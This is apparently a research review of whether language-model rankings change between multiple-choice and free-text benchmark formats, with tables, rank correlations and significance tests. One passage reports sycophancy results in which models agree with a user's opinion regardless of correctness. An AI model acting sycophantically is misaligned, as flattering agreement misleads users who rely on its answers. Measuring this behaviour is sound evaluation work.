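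Six providers each contributed a smaller and a larger model. The larger model led by an average of 13.4 points without options and 10.1 with them, and the options narrowed its lead in all six pairs. Blind guessing among four options would narrow the lead by almost exactly this much, since 13.4 × 3/4 ≈ 10.1. But the match may be a coincidence, because guessing would have raised the mean score only from 50.9% to 63.2%, and the options clearly helped more than that. They also helped the larger models more, closing about 70% of the gap between their free-text score and a perfect one, compared with about 60% for the smaller models.

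Whether the gap between large and small models grew also depends on how it is measured. Removing the answer options raised GPT-5.6 Luna's lead over GPT-OSS 20B from 12.4 to 16.0 percentage points, but GPT-OSS went from making 2.2 times as many mistakes as Luna to 1.5 times as many. The researchers acknowledge that the gap does not widen when they compare odds instead of percentage points. With only six pairs, the increase in percentage points also narrowly misses statistical significance after a strict correction for the number of tests they ran.

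The order changed only in the middle of the ranking. The first four models and the last one kept their places, and 6 of the 66 possible pairs swapped order. The table lists those pairs, with the model that scored higher on multiple choice first.

| Pair | Lead in multiple choice (points) | Lead in free text (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B over GPT-OSS 20B | 8.7 | −1.4 |
| MedGemma 4B over Ministral 8B | 6.2 | −2.4 |
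| Qwen 3.5 9B over GPT-OSS 20B | 5.9 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma 27B over Llama 4 Maverick | 1.6 | −4.9 |
| MedGemma 4B over GPT-OSS 20B | 1.4 | −11.1 |
| MedGemma 27B over Mistral Large 3 | 1.2 | −8.6 |

The Spearman correlation condenses such changes into one number. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

MedGemma 27B fell from fifth to eighth and GPT-OSS 20B rose from tenth to seventh, so each adds 9 to the sum of squared rank differences. That sum is 26, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 156/1,716 ≈ 0.91. This is within the range that Eltahir and colleagues found when they pooled the options of several questions. But a high correlation is easy to get when the models differ widely in ability. Without the top four models, it drops to 0.69, which is more relevant to someone choosing among the other eight.

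Some of the swaps may be due to chance. With 2,576 questions, luck could account for a lead of up to about 2 points in multiple choice or 3 points in free text. Of the six pairs that swap order, only Qwen 3.5 9B and GPT-OSS 20B differ by more than that in both formats. In the other five, one of the two leads is small enough to be due to chance.

Even that one reversal may not be due to the answer options. Counting the prompt, Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question in multiple choice and about 530 in free text. Its reasoning mode was on in the multiple-choice test, and it evidently reasoned far less in free text. GPT-OSS went from about 1,900 tokens to 900. The two MedGemma models, which lost places in the other five swaps, used only about 180 and 210 tokens per question in free text. Qwen and the two MedGemma models, the three that other models overtook, had the largest drops in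 token use, to roughly a tenth of their multiple-choice levels. Shorter prompts may account for part of the drop, but a loss of reasoning could explain much of the reordering.

### Studies in which the order held

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search on questions about same-day BBC reports. They asked one day's questions in both formats, which gave 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% on five-option multiple choice and between 70.2% and 71.1% in free text, depending on which of three model graders marked the answers. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats with all three graders.

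The weaker chatbots lost more points when the format changed, so the leads grew and the order stayed the same. GPT-4o mini, the weakest, lost 22 points, while Grok 4 lost 13 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11. The chatbots' scores were also far apart to begin with, ranging from 69.0% to 95.6% in the main two-week test. Gemini 3 Pro's place in the ranking is less certain than the others because it answered only 100 of the 150 questions, in four of the six languages.

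The gaps varied less between models in a study of scaffolds, programs that wrap a model and may split its task into several requests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 50 MMLU questions in both formats. Each model answered every question twice per format, once directly and once by combining the answers to three separate requests. The models got 427 of 500 answers right with options (85.4%) and 381 without (76.2%). Each model's gap was between 7 and 11 points, so changing the format could not have reversed a lead of more than 4 points.

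Scores can also fall while the differences between models stay almost the same. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the options from GPQA Diamond questions and compared 11 models. Mean accuracy fell from 66% to 51% and the top score from 91% to 77%, so the top score stayed about 25 points above the mean.

When most models score close to zero, their order means little because a few lucky answers can decide it. In *TRIAD* (2026), a test of how models handle ambiguity across several media, free-text accuracy was roughly a tenth of multiple-choice accuracy. *TRIAD* treats the free-text scores as a lower bound, not as a ranking.

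### How strong is the evidence for changes of place?

The best-known evidence that format changes the order of models comes from Chandak and colleagues, who compared 17 models on the questions in GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro that make sense without answer options. They found statistically significant changes in rank on both benchmarks when models answered in free text instead of choosing an option. Gemma 3 27B and R1-Distill Llama 70B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Small commercial models such as GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise.

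The GPQA Diamond part has only 126 questions. For a model with an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 126) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 6.2 points if their errors are independent. If one model is truly 2 points better, the other will still come out ahead in more than a third of such tests. Close models will often swap places between formats for this reason alone. The 493 questions from MMLU-Pro halve the standard error to 2.2 points, so changes of place there are better supported.

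Researchers can do better with a paired test, which uses the fact that both models answered the same questions. Suppose A gets 76 of the 126 questions right and B gets 64, a lead of 9.5 points. Treated as independent, the scores are about 1.5 standard errors apart, which could easily be chance. Now suppose both models got 56 of the same questions right, so that A alone was right on 20 and B alone on 8. McNemar's test considers only those 28 questions:

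(20 − 8) / √(20 + 8) ≈ 2.3

A result above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The paired test removes the noise added by questions that both models got right or both got wrong, since those questions don't help show which model is better.

To show that two models change places, researchers need one model to clearly outscore the other in one format and the reverse in the other format. A significant difference between the two models' format gaps is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the size of the lead changed. *From Small to Large* also uses McNemar's test, but to compare each model with itself across formats. That confirms the fall in every model's score but does not test whether the models' order changed.

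Gringras found a much larger reversal on 70 questions about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion whether or not it is right. GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion in 57.1% of its answers with options and 60.0% without. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 42.1% and 75.0%, so GPT-5.2 led by 15 points with options and trailed by 15 without. Both models scored lower with options here, perhaps because the list shows them the flattering answer. With 70 questions, each lead is a little under two standard errors if a model's two answers to the same question usually agree. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the free text, so a difference in marking may also have contributed.

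On the bias benchmark BBQ, the same five models were harder to tell apart in free text, where they all scored near the maximum. Their scores ranged from 97.5% to 100%, compared with 90.0% to 96.7% in multiple choice.

### Two formats on law exams

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) collected law exams from the University of Zurich for *LEXam*. Seven models answered open questions, which need a long explanation, and 385 multiple-choice questions in versions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options. Three language models graded each open answer, and the lowest mark counted. These marks measure quality on a scale up to 100, while multiple-choice accuracy is the share of correct answers, so the difference between the two scores is not a meaningful measure of the format's effect, but the order of the models can still be compared.

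| Model | Open questions (mark) | 4 options (%) | 32 options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 68.6 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.9 | 60.9 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 58.0 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.9 | 53.7 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.5 | 58.6 | 16.0 |
| o3-mini | 48.1 | 50.0 | 17.0 |

The ranking of models with 4 options has a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the ranking on open questions, but only 0.64 with the ranking on the same multiple-choice questions with 32 options. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was third with 4 options and last with 32. The ranking with 32 options correlates at 0.93 with the ranking on open questions, so the 0.75 is not clear evidence that the multiple-choice format itself changes the ranking.

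Much of this is noise, because the four-option scores have standard errors of about 2.5 points and the models in third to sixth place are within 5 points of each other. Gemini and Claude came first and second in every version. The open questions also differ from the multiple-choice ones, which came from only ten courses, so even many more questions would not isolate the effect of format.

### Filtering, marking and reply length

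Unsuitable questions can change the order of models. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also fell considerably when Chandak and colleagues used all of MMLU-Pro, but not when they used only the filtered questions. If a question refers to a missing list, one model may point out the problem while another guesses what the list contained, and only the second can earn a mark. Gringras found 3 such questions among the 50 from MMLU. Excluding this 6% of the questions reduced the gap by about a third, from 8.8 to 6.0 points, when the models answered directly.

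The choice of grader seems to matter less. Chandak and colleagues graded the answers with three models and found no significant changes in ranking from one grader to another. In the news study, all three graders agreed on 94.7% of the answers. A grader's errors can change the ranking only if its error rate differs between the models being tested.

Reply length is harder to rule out as a cause, because models write longer replies in multiple choice, which gives them more chances to correct themselves. The options themselves cause some of the extra length, but some may come from a setting or a prompt, which seems likely for Qwen 3.5 9B in the medical study.

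Limits on reply length can also remove questions from the comparison. In the GPQA Diamond experiment with 18 models, only 79 of 130 questions had a usable free-text answer from every model, because some replies were cut short and some models refused to answer. The excluded questions were mostly the hardest.

### Possible causes of unequal gaps

Developers who train or select models for high multiple-choice scores may improve the models' ability to choose answers more than their ability to produce them. Chandak and colleagues suggest this as one reason some models with public weights fell in the rankings. A small model that Hao and colleagues trained on financial instructions showed this pattern, gaining over 12 points in multiple choice and almost nothing in free text. But nobody has shown that this explains the changes in the rankings.

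*From Small to Large* cites the two MedGemma models as evidence because they were trained on medical data and lost the most points. Their very short replies are one reason to doubt this evidence, and the results on MedBullets, the newest of the three question sets, are another. On that set, MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points, the average for all the models, and two general models lost the most.

The gap might also depend on whether the models saw the test questions in training. The medical study measured familiarity by asking models to reconstruct a question from its options alone, which the best models managed about a quarter of the time. On questions they could reconstruct, the models' accuracy fell from 88.4% to 62.9% without options. On the others it fell further, from 81.0% to 48.4%. If the models had mainly memorised which letter was correct, accuracy should have fallen more on the familiar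 questions. But easy questions are probably easier to reconstruct, so the result is weak evidence of how much memorised answers contribute.

Tuning for conversation may also explain why some models rose in the rankings. Chandak and colleagues point out that the commercial models that rose are optimised for chat, where users write questions without answer options. But GPT-4o mini, one of those models, had the largest gap of the six chatbots in the news study. None of these studies compared the same model before and after such tuning, which would be a good test of this explanation.

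The evidence on model size is mixed. In the medical and news studies, smaller models usually lost more points without options, yet Raman and colleagues found that large models and reasoning models gained the most from having them. Both can be true, because a weak model guesses on more questions while a strong one makes better use of the options. Even within a family, the smaller model does not always lose more. In the triage study, Gemma 3 12B led Gemma 3 4B by 27 points with options but tied with it in free text.

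Compression can also affect the two formats differently. In the pruning study, the pruned Qwen3-8B could often still choose an answer that it could no longer write, although smaller Qwen models did not show this pattern. A full model's multiple-choice score therefore does not reliably predict how well a compressed copy will write answers. None of the rankings compared here includes a model both before and after compression.

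Some effects of format are similar for most models and so don't change their order. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compared choosing by letter with the cloze method and found that the better method depended mainly on the task and tended to be the same across models. If the questions determine most of the score gap between formats, models tested on the same questions will have similar gaps and will rarely change rank.

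### What a one-format ranking can tell a reader

A model with a large lead in multiple choice will probably also lead in free text. The format gaps of different models differed by at most 4 points on the MMLU questions, 11 in the news study and 16 in the medical study. A lead larger than this spread cannot reverse within the same test, and the largest lead that did reverse in the medical study was 8.7 points. These figures apply to questions of fact, but on the sycophancy questions a 15-point lead reversed.

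Many leads on current leaderboards are much smaller. The top ten models in Vals AI's GPQA Diamond ranking are within 2.3 points of each other, so we can infer almost nothing from their scores about how they would rank on free-text answers.

A multiple-choice ranking also doesn't show how high the free-text scores would be. Scores fell from 82% in multiple choice to 51% in free text on the medical test, from 85% to 76% on the MMLU test, and from 87% to 71% on the news test. The ranking also doesn't show which questions a model can answer without answer options. Using audio recordings, Huang and colleagues compared models' free-text answers to questions they had got right in multiple choice with their answers to questions they had got wrong. Answers to the questions they had got right scored higher only 65% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Such disagreements between formats can average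 out over a whole test and leave the ranking unchanged.

Someone who needs written answers can use a multiple-choice ranking to make a shortlist, then test those models in free text with the reasoning settings they will use in practice. If two models differ on a quarter of the questions, with one right and the other wrong, 400 questions are enough for a 5-point difference in score to equal two standard errors.
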